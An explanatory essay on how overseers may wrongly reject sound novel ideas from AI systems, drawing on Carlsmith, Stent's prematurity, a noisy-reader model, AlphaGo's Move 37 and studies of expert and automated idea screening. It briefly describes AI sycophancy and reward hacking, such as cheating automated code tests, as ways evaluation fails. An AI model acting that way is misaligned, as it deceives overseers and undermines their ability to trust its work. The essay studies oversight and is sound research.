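# Premature dismissal of sound new ideas from AI systems as an oversight failure

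## What is premature dismissal of an AI's idea?

Premature dismissal is the rejection of a sound and valuable idea by someone who lacks the concepts or evidence needed to see its merit. Scientists have argued about such rejections for decades, mostly over cases from the history of biology. The question now also applies to AI systems, which have begun to write philosophy and research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). An overseer (a person, panel or automated judge) decides which of that writing to credit, use or reward. The overseer's first impression matters little when an experiment or proof can settle whether an idea is sound, but otherwise the overseer may have little else to rely on.

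Suppose a laboratory has an AI write 1,000 short papers on what honesty means for an AI system. Staff read each paper for twenty minutes and keep a few. This would take one person about eight working weeks, while spending a full day on each paper would take about four years. So the staff judge the papers by immediate plausibility, which is how likely an idea seems to be right on a first reading, given what the reader already knows.

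In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) expects AI systems to face decisions very unlike the ones people are used to, and to have to extend concepts such as honesty to those decisions, sometimes with no chance to ask a human. (Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but wrote the piece in his own name.) In one of his cases, an AI has to decide whether an interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulative, and cannot explain the situation to a person.

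Suppose that in paper 412 the AI proposes that when a system runs as thousands of copies, honesty is a property of all the copies together. Each copy can tell its own listener only truths, but because the copies pick different truths for different listeners, a whole town can still end up believing something false. A reader who thinks of honesty as a matter between one speaker and one sentence may well write "changes the subject" in the margin and move on. If the idea is sound and the laboratory could have used it, the reader has dismissed it prematurely.

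Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some concepts have no single correct extension to new cases, and that people still care a great deal how they are extended. For a paper on honesty, "sound" may therefore mean that people would endorse the proposal after thinking it through properly. This standard is weaker than truth in physics, but a reader who judges the proposal after twenty minutes can still be wrong.

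Any paper in the pile meets one of four fates. The numbers below are invented, to give a sense of proportion.

| | Staff keep it | Staff reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and valuable | 10 papers (correct) | 10 papers (false rejection) |
| Unsound or empty | 20 papers (false acceptance) | 960 papers (correct) |

A false rejection occurs when staff turn down an idea that is sound and valuable, and a false acceptance occurs when they credit one that is unsound or empty. Crediting an idea can mean only agreeing to spend more effort on it, as staff do when they keep a paper, without committing to believe it. People will go on working with the thirty kept papers, so they have some chance of noticing that twenty are bad. Nobody plans to reopen the other 970, about one in a hundred of which was falsely rejected.

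No one knows how many papers belong in the top row today. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rated the philosophical answers of current models above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. This is one writer's impression, unsupported by measurement. If he is right, the row may be nearly empty. He also expects future systems to do somewhat better than the best human philosophers, and the row would then fill up with papers that are hard to read for the right reasons.

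### Work that only argument can judge

In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorted research into three domains by how people evaluate it. The honesty papers belong to one of them.

In one domain, which he calls "number go up", engineers judge ideas by a clear quantitative metric, such as a score for how well a model predicts internet text. A strange idea for improving the score doesn't have to look sensible to anyone, because the engineers can run it and see the result.

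In normal science the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was any good, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. People disagree about these things, but Carlsmith thinks they have a fairly strong record of settling them, because experiments keep testing ideas and formal methods let people check mathematics reliably even without a computer.

In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. He also includes some alignment research, such as the early proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge and attempts to define an agent formally.

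On this test, research is conceptual if people can check it by neither experiment nor formal proof at the time they have to judge it. How much conceptual skill went into producing it makes no difference. Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A routine essay about life in 2100 does count, because nobody can check it against the facts about 2100 when they have to judge it. Whether work counts as conceptual can also change over time. Carlsmith points out that researchers have become able to test some older theoretical claims about deceptive AI systems because the systems have improved.

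*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line around questions. It defines a question as conceptual if nobody can realistically get at the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers, is not conceptual in this sense, because mathematicians know what would count as settling it. Cooper and colleagues add that many important areas mix both sorts of question, and honesty is surely one of them. The laboratory could measure how often a model states falsehoods, but it would first have to decide what counts as an honest answer from thousands of copies, which is the question in paper 412.

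Carlsmith believes that thinking about conceptual work does give some signal, and that analytic philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. But he calls the human record of evaluating such work "pretty weak" compared with normal science, because the disagreements are so widespread and last so long.

### Which kind of evaluation failure is it?

Carlsmith lists three ways evaluation can fail even when an AI has no hidden plan to deceive anyone. In sycophancy, the AI writes content that plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluation process. In reward hacking, the AI cheats more directly, for instance by getting round the automatic tests on code. In cluelessness, the overseer does not know what to think of a given type of output.

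Sycophancy and reward hacking both end with an overseer approving something bad, so neither describes what happened to paper 412. Cluelessness is a much closer description. In the laboratory, a reader has twenty minutes per paper and a form with two boxes, neither of which is "I cannot tell." With 999 other papers waiting, a reader who cannot judge a paper will usually reject it.

Carlsmith's account of cluelessness only partly fits premature dismissal, though. He describes a clueless overseer as having no settled view, and in a footnote he separates this from sycophancy, where the overseer actively but wrongly approves. His list, which he says is not exhaustive, doesn't include an overseer who actively but wrongly disapproves. The reader of paper 412 may have felt no uncertainty at all, since "changes the subject" is a confident remark. Premature dismissal seems to cover both the reader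 who is lost and rejects the idea by default, and the reader who lacks a concept without noticing and feels sure.

Most discussion of failed oversight concerns the opposite mistake, accepting unsound work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that reviewers will miss errors in AI-written alignment research, and that a laboratory will then deploy a dangerous system it believes to be safe. In discussing how unreliable scientific judgement has been, they also note that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas. But the example they develop, the luminiferous aether, is a false acceptance. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in this medium for light waves without good evidence.

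Bowkis and colleagues also describe a failure in which humans and AI agents together find no way to align the next system. They set it aside, partly, it seems, because the people involved would at least know that they had failed. False rejection complicates this reasoning. A laboratory may lack a solution because the AI never produced one, or because it produced one that a reader rejected after twenty minutes. In both cases the staff would know that they had no solution, but in the second they would not know that the AI had given them one.

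They also raise the possibility that future alignment solutions will rest on concepts alien to human ones, so people would be unable to identify errors in them. People would presumably find the merits of these solutions just as hard to identify.

### Rejections of other kinds

Plenty of rejections are not premature dismissals, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would have changed the verdict.

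A rejection is careless if the reader already had every concept needed but skimmed page two, was tired, or marked the paper down because an AI wrote it. Another careful hour would have been enough to fix that. The reader of paper 412 could spend the extra hour and come out more convinced that the AI had muddled two things, because the reader lacks a way of thinking about honesty that applies to groups of speakers. In practice, the line between these two kinds of rejection is blurry. A good reader might develop the missing concept unaided in a month, so whether spending only twenty minutes was careless depends on how much effort one thinks the reader should have given the paper.

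A correct rejection and a premature dismissal can look the same to the reader, who is equally puzzled in both cases. Most papers that seem to change the subject do change it. Whether a dismissal is premature depends on the paper, so nobody can identify premature dismissals by asking overseers how they felt. The next section explains why careful people with good habits make this mistake.

Shelving a paper postpones work on it without requiring a verdict on its merit. The staff might think paper 412 is promising but have nobody free to work on it before the spring. They can file it with a note saying so, which gives later readers an accurate account, whereas a note dismissing a sound paper as confused would mislead them. The laboratory loses the idea in either case if nobody returns to the paper.

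### Stent's premature discoveries

The word "premature" comes from an older argument about scientific discovery. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed that a discovery is premature if its implications cannot be connected "by a series of simple logical steps" to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge. He wanted a definition that did more than repeat that nobody had appreciated the discovery.

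Stent's main case was Oswald Avery, who with two colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA could pass a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Geneticists knew about the result, but at a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing reference. Stent argued that biochemists thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, with the same four units repeating in regular order, much as starch repeats. Such a molecule could not carry information, so no simple steps led from Avery's result to anything geneticists accepted. By 1952 other chemists had shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase then found that a virus infects bacteria mainly by injecting its DNA, biologists almost at once took up the idea that DNA carries hereditary information.

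Others have disputed both the Avery case and Stent's criterion. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote a reply on the "alleged" prematurity of Avery's work, but *Scientific American* did not publish it. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) uses "premature" differently, for discoveries that scientists fail to attend to in time and later describe as having been ahead of their time. A laboratory can't apply that definition when it is deciding whether to pursue an idea, because it depends on what scientists say later. Stent meant his criterion to be usable in the present, and he applied it to then-recent experiments in which psychologists claimed to transfer a memory from one animal to another by injecting tissue extract. He doubted the results and called the theory premature "whether true or false".

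That phrase shows that his definition leaves out soundness, which matters for deciding whether a rejection is a mistake. A premature claim can be wrong, and a laboratory is right to reject a paper that is both premature and wrong. Ernest Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, reworded the definition to cover claims and hypotheses, which at least removes the suggestion that anything premature must be a discovery.

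Stent also judged an idea by what a whole field accepts, but a particular reader decides whether to dismiss it. Suppose that philosophers who study group responsibility already have the concept that paper 412 needs. By Stent's standard the paper is not premature, since a few easy steps connect it to accepted work. A machine-learning engineer who has never read those philosophers will still dismiss it. Hook describes a partly similar split in the Avery case. Other microbiologists soon repeated the experiments, but most geneticists worked on higher organisms, had no biochemical training and could not assess the objection that stray protein had contaminated the samples. Hook writes that most of these geneticists neither accepted nor rejected the claim, which is fairly close to Carlsmith's cluelessness.

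A third difficulty, which Stent had no reason to consider, is that the generally accepted knowledge about honesty is much less clear than the canon of genetics was in 1944. Philosophers persistently disagree about honesty, and a clever writer could probably connect almost any proposal to some respectable position. A laboratory judging conceptual work can therefore use Stent's idea that a reader may not be in a position to see a proposal's merit, but it cannot easily use his test.

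### Where a verdict takes effect

According to Hook, people may accept a new scientific claim at once or slowly, ignore it, reject it, or keep arguing about it. An ignored claim can still be accepted later because the article stays in the library, as Avery's did. The laboratory has no way to keep an idea available between acceptance and rejection unless it creates one, and a rejection of paper 412 can take effect at three different points.

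The simplest form of premature dismissal happens when staff choose among an AI's outputs. They drop the paper containing the idea and use others. They lose one idea, which they could still recover if they kept the file.

Developers may also use the verdict to change the AI. Carlsmith notes that they can train directly on an evaluation signal, or use it to adjust the system by trial and error until the output looks right. In approval training, developers train an AI to produce more of what overseers, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. A mistaken "no" can then affect the AI's later papers too, a problem that needs separate treatment.

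Finally, verdicts steer further research. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as automation proceeds, human researchers will act more like a funding body, reviewing results and deciding where resources go. They consider this steering hard to supervise, because someone has to judge whether a direction is worth pursuing at all. If the staff reject paper 412, they will not ask for the forty follow-up papers in which the AI might have worked out its proposal, answered the obvious objections and found a clear example. Stent similarly complained that although geneticists had noticed Avery's result, and some thought it important, they did not seem able to build on it.

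## Why would a careful overseer reject a sound new idea?

Geneticists came to accept Avery's result partly because Hershey and Chase could run another experiment. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why this matters by distinguishing two ways to judge an idea. One is new external evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a successful use, which counts for or against the idea regardless of how convincing it sounds. The other is internal discernment, which means judging whether the idea seems plausible and elegant, and whether it is consistent with itself and with what people already know.

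Natural selection uses only external evidence, since nothing in the process understands what it is doing. Mathematicians built modern mathematics by discernment alone, without proof-checking software. Most intellectual progress uses both. Byrnes calls external evidence the fuel and discernment "the engine and steering wheel", because someone has to work out which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

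Byrnes thinks discernment can improve with practice even when nothing outside ever confirms it, as it does in people who spend years thinking about mathematics. He doesn't regard it as a poor substitute for evidence. He sees a "kernel of truth" in an imagined cynic's claim that fields without external checks, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years, but he thinks the claim is much too strong.

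Byrnes also argues that bad ideas die in science and survive in philosophy because scientists can gather evidence that philosophers can't. In a science like biology, a few people with good discernment work out what is going on from hints and indirect evidence, while others fail to see it. The few then collect more and more direct evidence until the rest give in. Defenders of plate tectonics, for instance, could always go back to the mid-Atlantic ridge for another line of evidence. Philosophers have no comparable source of evidence, so bad ideas persist, nobody can establish that the people who hold them are bad at philosophy, and those people get promoted and hire others like themselves.

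Byrnes's explanation concerns bad ideas that survive, but the same process also rescues good ideas that most people rejected at first. Without it, a mistaken rejection can last indefinitely. Byrnes puts much of the blame on people with poor discernment, but a simple model suggests that even a reader who makes no reasoning errors will reject most of the best unfamiliar ideas, so a laboratory would need more than better readers.

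### A fair reader with a noisy impression

Suppose each paper in the laboratory's pile has a merit, m, and that merits follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A paper with m = 2 is better than about 98 in every 100.

The reader cannot see the paper's true quality, m. Instead, the reader forms an impression, s, which equals m plus a random error with standard deviation d. The error is typically small when the reader knows the subject well and large when the paper is unfamiliar, so d is larger for unfamiliar papers.

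A sensible reader combines the impression, s, with what they expected before opening the paper. Their best guess at its merit then was 0, with a variance of 1, and the impression has an error variance of d². The standard method weights each by one divided by its variance, so the prior guess gets a weight of 1 and the impression gets 1/d². The weighted average is s/(1 + d²), which is closer to 0 when the impression is noisier.

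Staff keep a paper if its estimated merit exceeds 1, so the impression must exceed 1 + d². The table compares a familiar kind of paper with an unfamiliar kind.

| | Familiar (d = 0.5) | Unfamiliar (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Impression needed | 1.25 | 5 |
| Chance that staff keep an excellent paper (m = 2) | 93% | 7% |
| Share of all papers that staff keep | 13% | 1.3% |
| Share of papers with m above 1 that staff keep | 64% | 4.5% |

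If paper 412, on honesty across thousands of copies, is excellent and unfamiliar, the reader must form an impression two and a half times as good as the paper deserves to accept it, which happens about one time in fifteen.

The reader in this model has no prejudice against new ideas. Suppose two papers both make an impression of 2. One discusses whether an AI may tell white lies, which the reader has thought about for years. Its estimated merit is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the staff keep it. The other is paper 412, whose estimated merit is 2/5 = 0.4, so the staff reject it. The reader liked both equally but was right to trust the second impression less. Among unfamiliar papers that make an impression of 2, three in four have a merit below 1.

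A supervisor who went through these rejections one at a time would find nothing to correct. Telling the reader to be bolder would mostly bring in weak papers. Yet out of 1,000 unfamiliar papers, about 159 have a merit above 1, and the staff keep 13, of which about 7 deserve it. Some 150 deserving papers end up in the reject pile. (That is many more good papers than a real pile is likely to hold, because a bar of 1 is generous.)

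The laboratory's mistake is to treat a weakly informed estimate as final. An estimate of 0.4 leaves a 25% chance that an unfamiliar paper's merit is above 1, and a 9% chance for a familiar paper. The two papers should get the same verdict today, but there is much more reason to look again at the unfamiliar one. The reader's form has only "keep" and "reject" boxes, so it can't record this difference. If closer study reduced d, the reader's error, from 2 to 0.5, the chance of keeping an excellent paper would rise from 7% to 93%. Closer study takes effort, though, and a laboratory whose submissions are poor enough would be right to skip it.

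### What happens when the assumptions change

The model assumes that unfamiliar papers are as good on average as familiar ones and vary as much in merit. It also assumes that the reader's errors average zero, that the reader knows how large they tend to be, and that the bar stays at 1. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and some matter far more than others. Each row below changes something for unfamiliar papers and keeps d at 2.

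| Change | Impression needed | Excellent papers (m = 2) kept | All unfamiliar papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7% | 1.3% |
| Average merit is −0.5 | 7 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Merit varies twice as widely (standard deviation 2) | 2 | 50% | 24% |
| Average merit is −0.5 and merit varies twice as widely | 2.5 | 40% | 14% |
| Impressions run 1 too low and the reader doesn't know | 5 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
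| Impressions run 1 too high and the reader doesn't know | 5 | 16% | 3.7% |
| Reader takes impressions at face value | 1 | 69% | 33% |
| Staff lower the bar to 0.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 13% |

Most strange ideas are probably bad, and a reader who knows this should be harder on them. When the average merit of unfamiliar papers falls to −0.5, an excellent one has almost no chance of being kept. The same fall for familiar papers would only cut an excellent paper's chance from 93% to 89%. A bad reputation does more damage to unfamiliar papers because readers who can't judge a paper well have to rely on the reputation of its category. The total loss may still shrink, because a worse set of papers contains fewer excellent ones.

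If unfamiliar papers vary more in merit than familiar ones, the result can reverse. A strong impression is then more likely to come from real merit, so the reader trusts it more. With twice the spread, the staff keep 24% of unfamiliar papers, against 13% of familiar ones. Even if the unfamiliar papers are also worse on average, the staff keep about as large a share of them as of familiar papers. Plenty of people would describe new ideas this way, as mostly worse and occasionally much better. The argument therefore depends on the size of the spread, which the model does not determine. A 50% chance of keeping a paper with m = 2 also means that about half of such papers are still rejected.

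A reader may find strange work irritating and mark it down without noticing, so that even fewer excellent papers get through. An AI that writes persuasively could bias the reader the other way, letting through more excellent papers but also more bad ones. A reader who knows the size of the bias can subtract it and restore the original 7%, but correcting for bias can't raise the figure any higher.

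Averaging the impressions of several readers reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If sixteen readers made independent errors, their average impression would have a d of 0.5, as good as one reader's impression of a familiar paper. But sixteen engineers who have never read any philosophy of group responsibility will tend to misjudge paper 412 in the same way, so averaging their impressions would help less.

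The model's careful reader dismisses unfamiliar work too often because they know that their impressions of it are unreliable. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyses a selector who lacks this knowledge, receiving unbiased estimates of candidates from two groups without knowing that the estimates for one group are noisier. In the pile of papers, a credulous reader like that would keep any paper with an impression above 1. They would keep 69% of excellent unfamiliar papers, but the staff would be keeping a third of all unfamiliar papers, and about seven in ten of those would fall below the bar.

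If the staff lower the bar to 0.5 for unfamiliar papers, they keep the same share of unfamiliar papers as of familiar ones, including 40% of the excellent unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar papers they keep have an average merit of about 0.7, compared with 1.4 for the familiar papers they keep. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad it is to keep a weak paper compared with rejecting an excellent one.

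Unfamiliar papers fare much worse when the staff have a fixed number of places than when they apply a fixed bar. Suppose half of 1,000 papers are unfamiliar, and the staff can develop only the ten with the highest estimates. The bar then rises to about 1.8, and an unfamiliar paper needs an impression above 9 to clear it. If the laboratory repeated this selection a hundred times, it could expect to pick about one unfamiliar paper in total. The problem gets worse if an AI writes more papers while the number of places stays the same, even if nobody's standards change.

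### What makes an impression noisy

In the model, d is just a number, but in practice it depends on the reader and the paper. Four things probably raise it in conceptual work, though how much each adds is guesswork.

The most ordinary reason is that the overseer lacks the background to judge the idea. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* notes that a selector who has seen fewer past cases from a group will make noisier estimates of it. A philosopher who has read fifty papers on lying has a rough sense of which kinds of argument tend to fail. Neither that philosopher nor an engineer has read fifty papers on honesty among copies of one program, because until recently no one had reason to write them.

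New vocabulary makes a sound idea harder to recognize. If paper 412 coins a term for the way its copies mislead the town, the term may mark a new distinction, rename something old, or hide a confusion. The reader can tell which only by applying the term to several cases, and twenty minutes isn't long enough for that. Unfamiliar terms may also help an unsound paper get through, so jargon makes reviewers more likely both to reject sound ideas and to accept unsound ones.

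Some ideas show their worth only after long development. Byrnes writes that people reach a good understanding after feeling confused and unsatisfied for a while, possibly a very long while. He repeats another writer's example of Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. Grothendieck wrote that he felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. A quick reading tests how fast someone picks up an idea, which Grothendieck thought he did poorly, and nearly every reader will still be confused at the end of it.

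The last source of noise is arguments that use concepts people don't have. Extra time may not help much with these, and it is unclear how much explanation would. In *What was so great about Move 37*, an online discussion of a famous move by a Go-playing program, the person who started the discussion suspects that humans can understand most strategies AI systems discover if someone explains them properly. The main developer of KataGo, a strong Go program, is less hopeful about Move 37. He says it rests on a general feel for which positions are better, which probably no one can usefully put into words. A philosophical argument with the same problem would be in serious trouble, because readers have only its words to judge it by.

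### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game has become the standard example of people failing to appreciate an AI's idea. AlphaGo put a stone where professionals would not normally play, and Google, which owns DeepMind, later put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000.

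Michael Redmond, a leading professional commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange and said, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move", according to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*. His broadcast partner, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. A Go player in the online discussion remembers Redmond placing the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it, apparently because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, found the move odd at first and then beautiful, according to a *Wired* report quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016). By his own account, he took about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the others. He had spent months around the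 program, so he was about as close as anyone to having the background needed to understand the move.

So at least on the English broadcast, the strongest judge present was much closer to "I cannot tell" than to "no". A tidier popular version appears in Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese rendering of an anniversary essay by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. It says that the professional commentators first thought the move was an error, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The original essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), credits this "single creative play" with demonstrating the potential of AI.

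AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one, but winning a game of more than 200 moves is weak evidence about any one of them. The KataGo developer reports that modern programs rate the move as good but not uniquely best. Their evaluation of the position hardly changes when AlphaGo plays it, and they rate Lee's reply as fine. The move is also less unusual by their standards than it was to people, and a recent version of KataGo gives it about a 25% probability before searching ahead. The move was sound, and the professionals of 2016 lacked the intuition to see it, but it did not win the game on its own.

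That correction is an example of external evidence, since anyone who doubts the legend can download KataGo and check the position. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) explains that this advantage comes from Go's deterministic rules and its single reward at the end, a win or a loss, so everyone agrees on who won.

AlphaGo also didn't need anyone's approval to play a move, and the human assistant who placed its stones had no veto. According to a University of Toronto interview about the match, human-like preferences guide the program's search at the start, but it can override them when it finds moves with better outcomes. If DeepMind had instead required a panel of professionals to approve each move on sight, the panel might well have rejected this one, and nobody would have had a reason to reconsider it.

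Go players have since learned from programs in a way that philosophers cannot easily copy. Professionals practise against them and get rapid, consistent corrections, which the KataGo developer thinks has mattered more than any particular new strategy. One amateur in the discussion says that some opening sequences have almost disappeared at his level because players heard that they were bad, although most of them lack the skill to see why. Amateurs can sensibly accept a program's judgment without understanding it, because the program wins games.

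An overseer reading paper 412 can't rely on a winning record in this way. An AI may have an excellent record in mathematics, but how far that carries over to the ethics of honesty is itself a conceptual question. Trying the idea out wouldn't settle whether it is sound either, because the staff would first have to agree on what counts as honesty to measure the result.

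## Do experts and automated checks reject novel ideas that deserve better?

The model of a fair but poorly informed reader predicts that careful people will reject most of the best unfamiliar ideas. Testing this requires ideas that real overseers have judged and a later way to tell which ones deserved a better verdict. Few studies have both. The closest are in empirical science, where experiments can eventually test an idea, so they cover the easier part of the problem.

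### What scientists look for in an AI's hypothesis

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of expert verdicts on AI ideas. The study began with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, but left out the paper's answer. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

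The team sent each author five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. The author rated how novel each one was, how feasible it would be to test, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. These raters knew the subject about as well as anyone could, since each had just written a paper on the same puzzle.

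Bao and colleagues then estimated how much each rating contributed to willingness to adopt. They compared hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so that differences in how generously scientists rate would not distort the result. With the other ratings held fixed, one extra point for probability of being true was associated with 0.31 extra points of willingness on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis that a scientist rated one point less likely to be true therefore needed about two and a half extra points of novelty to make up the difference.

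Between two ideas that seemed equally feasible and equally likely to be true, the scientists still slightly preferred the more novel one. But they also preferred hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers. The team measured resemblance with a standard score for how close two texts are in meaning, where 1 is a match. A hypothesis that scored 0.1 higher got about 0.13 more points for willingness, even after the team adjusted for the three quality ratings. It also got about 0.34 more points for probability, 0.23 more for feasibility and 0.32 fewer for novelty.

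These figures can be combined only roughly, because they come from separate regressions. Suppose one AI hypothesis is 0.1 further from a scientist's own than another is. It gains about 0.04 points of willingness because it seems more novel, but loses about 0.11 because it seems less likely to be true, 0.03 because it seems harder to test, and 0.13 for the lack of resemblance itself. The net loss is a little under a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, which is small. But it shows how people can sincerely value novelty and still prefer familiar ideas, because unfamiliar ones seem less likely to be true and people care more about that.

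Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas. Moving from the bottom of a field's citation ranking to the top lowered willingness by 0.16 points. When the team let this effect vary by field, most of it came from social science, where it was about 0.5 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 elsewhere. Senior scientists rated the ideas' novelty, feasibility and probability much as their junior colleagues did, so they don't seem to have been less willing because they saw less merit in the ideas. They could have been more conservative, but people with a full programme of research also have less capacity to take on someone else's hypothesis.

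### Preferences without an answer key

None of this shows that the scientists made mistakes. Bao and colleagues have no record of which hypotheses turned out to be true, so they cannot count false rejections. Putting probability ahead of novelty may be sensible, especially in biology and medicine, where the scientists gave probability the most weight and a failed experiment can cost a great deal.

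Even the preference for familiar ideas has an innocent explanation. The scientists had tested their own hypotheses, and many had presumably found support for them, so they could reasonably rate similar AI proposals as more likely to be true. The extra 0.13 points are harder to explain this way, because the regression already accounts for how probable the idea seemed. They might reflect scientists' attachment to their own ideas, or how well a familiar hypothesis suits a laboratory's plans and equipment.

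The study would also be unlikely to catch premature dismissal if it occurred. The raters already had the concepts they needed, and the models had to answer a puzzle as the field had framed it. Paper 412, the AI's proposal that honesty belongs to all the copies of a system together, instead changes the question, and a reader who dislikes the new question will probably not go on to rate the answer.

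AI ideas did worst in social science, the closest of the four fields to conceptual work. Scientists rated them less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than AI ideas in the other three fields. Bao and colleagues suggest that models imitate the consensus in their training data, and that social science, with its many competing interpretations, gives them little consensus to imitate. It may also be that social scientists judge everyone's ideas more harshly. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to find out which of the ideas were good.

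### Automated judges of merit

A laboratory with 1,000 papers to read may want another AI to screen them first. Bao and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. The models' ratings never correlated with the scientists' ratings at more than 0.35, so even the best model shared only about 12% of the variation in its ratings (the square of the correlation) with the scientists. The models also put most of their scores just above the middle of the scale, and rarely gave the very high and very low marks that scientists gave. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

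Human reviewers don't agree with each other very well either. In a study of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two reviewers preferred the same paper out of a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The team also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology and social science, the fields with the most data, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher between 62% and 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality rated. The comparison with the 61% is loose, because that figure concerns whole papers, but a model can apparently match experts' judgments about as often as experts agree with each other. If the scientists undervalue some kind of idea, a model trained to predict their ratings will presumably undervalue it too.

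### Mistaking a new idea for an old one

Some systems that produce research ideas in bulk include a novelty check, a narrower kind of automated verdict that can be compared with a later record. The check searches earlier papers and flags or discards ideas that somebody has already published. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that only 38% of the 24 working systems they examined had any reported method for checking novelty.

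A novelty check tests only whether an idea is new, regardless of its quality, but it can still cause a false rejection by misclassifying a new idea as an old one it resembles. Human readers make the same mistake. A philosopher might dismiss a paper as "just group responsibility again" when it resembles that idea but adds something new.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing checks and one of their own on 1,060 research proposals, all in AI. They built 400 of the proposals from later-realized ideas, which researchers went on to publish. To find these, they took 30 papers from the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, each cited by at least 50 papers dated after March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ends before that date, read the abstract of each NeurIPS paper and wrote 100 new ideas based on it.

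Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, split each of the 3,000 ideas into its separate contributions and compared these with the most similar papers from before and after the cutoff. An idea qualified if the later papers had established at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers had established none. The team drew 400 ideas at random from the 407 that qualified. The checks could search only the earlier papers, so a perfect check would let all 400 through.

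A check that never rejected anything would pass every novel proposal, so the team also needed proposals that deserved rejection. They took 95 recent papers and had a model disguise each one as a new proposal in four ways. The mildest disguise changed "we did" to "we propose". The hardest began from a different problem, renamed every method and reordered the contributions. This gave 380 copies, which a check should reject when the original paper is among those it searches. The team then removed the originals from the search and ran the checks again. This time, the same proposals should pass.

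| Check | Copies rejected, original present (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent* | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| Si filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2* | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
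| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval* | 0 | 0 | 0% |

(ClaimNov is the team's own check. They also built the OpenNovelty-style check, in imitation of an existing tool. The Si filter comes from an idea-generating system by Chenglei Si and colleagues. An asterisk marks a check that had no rule of its own for rejecting an idea, so the team supplied one.)

Several of the checks that catch nearly every copy tend to reject ideas whether or not they are copies. The Si filter rejected all 380 copies, and it still rejected 359 of them after the papers they copied were removed. ScholarEval rejected nothing, so it raised no false alarms. Among the existing checks, only CoI-Agent both caught most of the copies (368) and rejected few of the later-realized ideas (3.8%).

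The rules that the checks apply explain some of these differences. AI Scientist v1, from the company Sakana AI, searches the literature for up to ten rounds and counts the idea as not novel if it hasn't reached a decision by then. The laboratory's reader, whose form has no box for "I cannot tell", also counts undecided ideas as not novel. The Si filter compares an idea with the five closest papers one by one and rejects it if any of them seems to have the same problem and approach. If each comparison wrongly found a match one time in five, independently of the others, the filter would reject about two in three new ideas. CoI-Agent, by contrast, rejects only near-duplicates.

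The figure for ResearchAgent deserves some caution. ResearchAgent was designed to rate an idea's originality from 1 to 5 to help improve the idea, not to decide whether to reject it. Liu and colleagues counted every rating of 3 or below as a rejection, and under that rule ResearchAgent rejects almost everything.

### Judging one claim at a time

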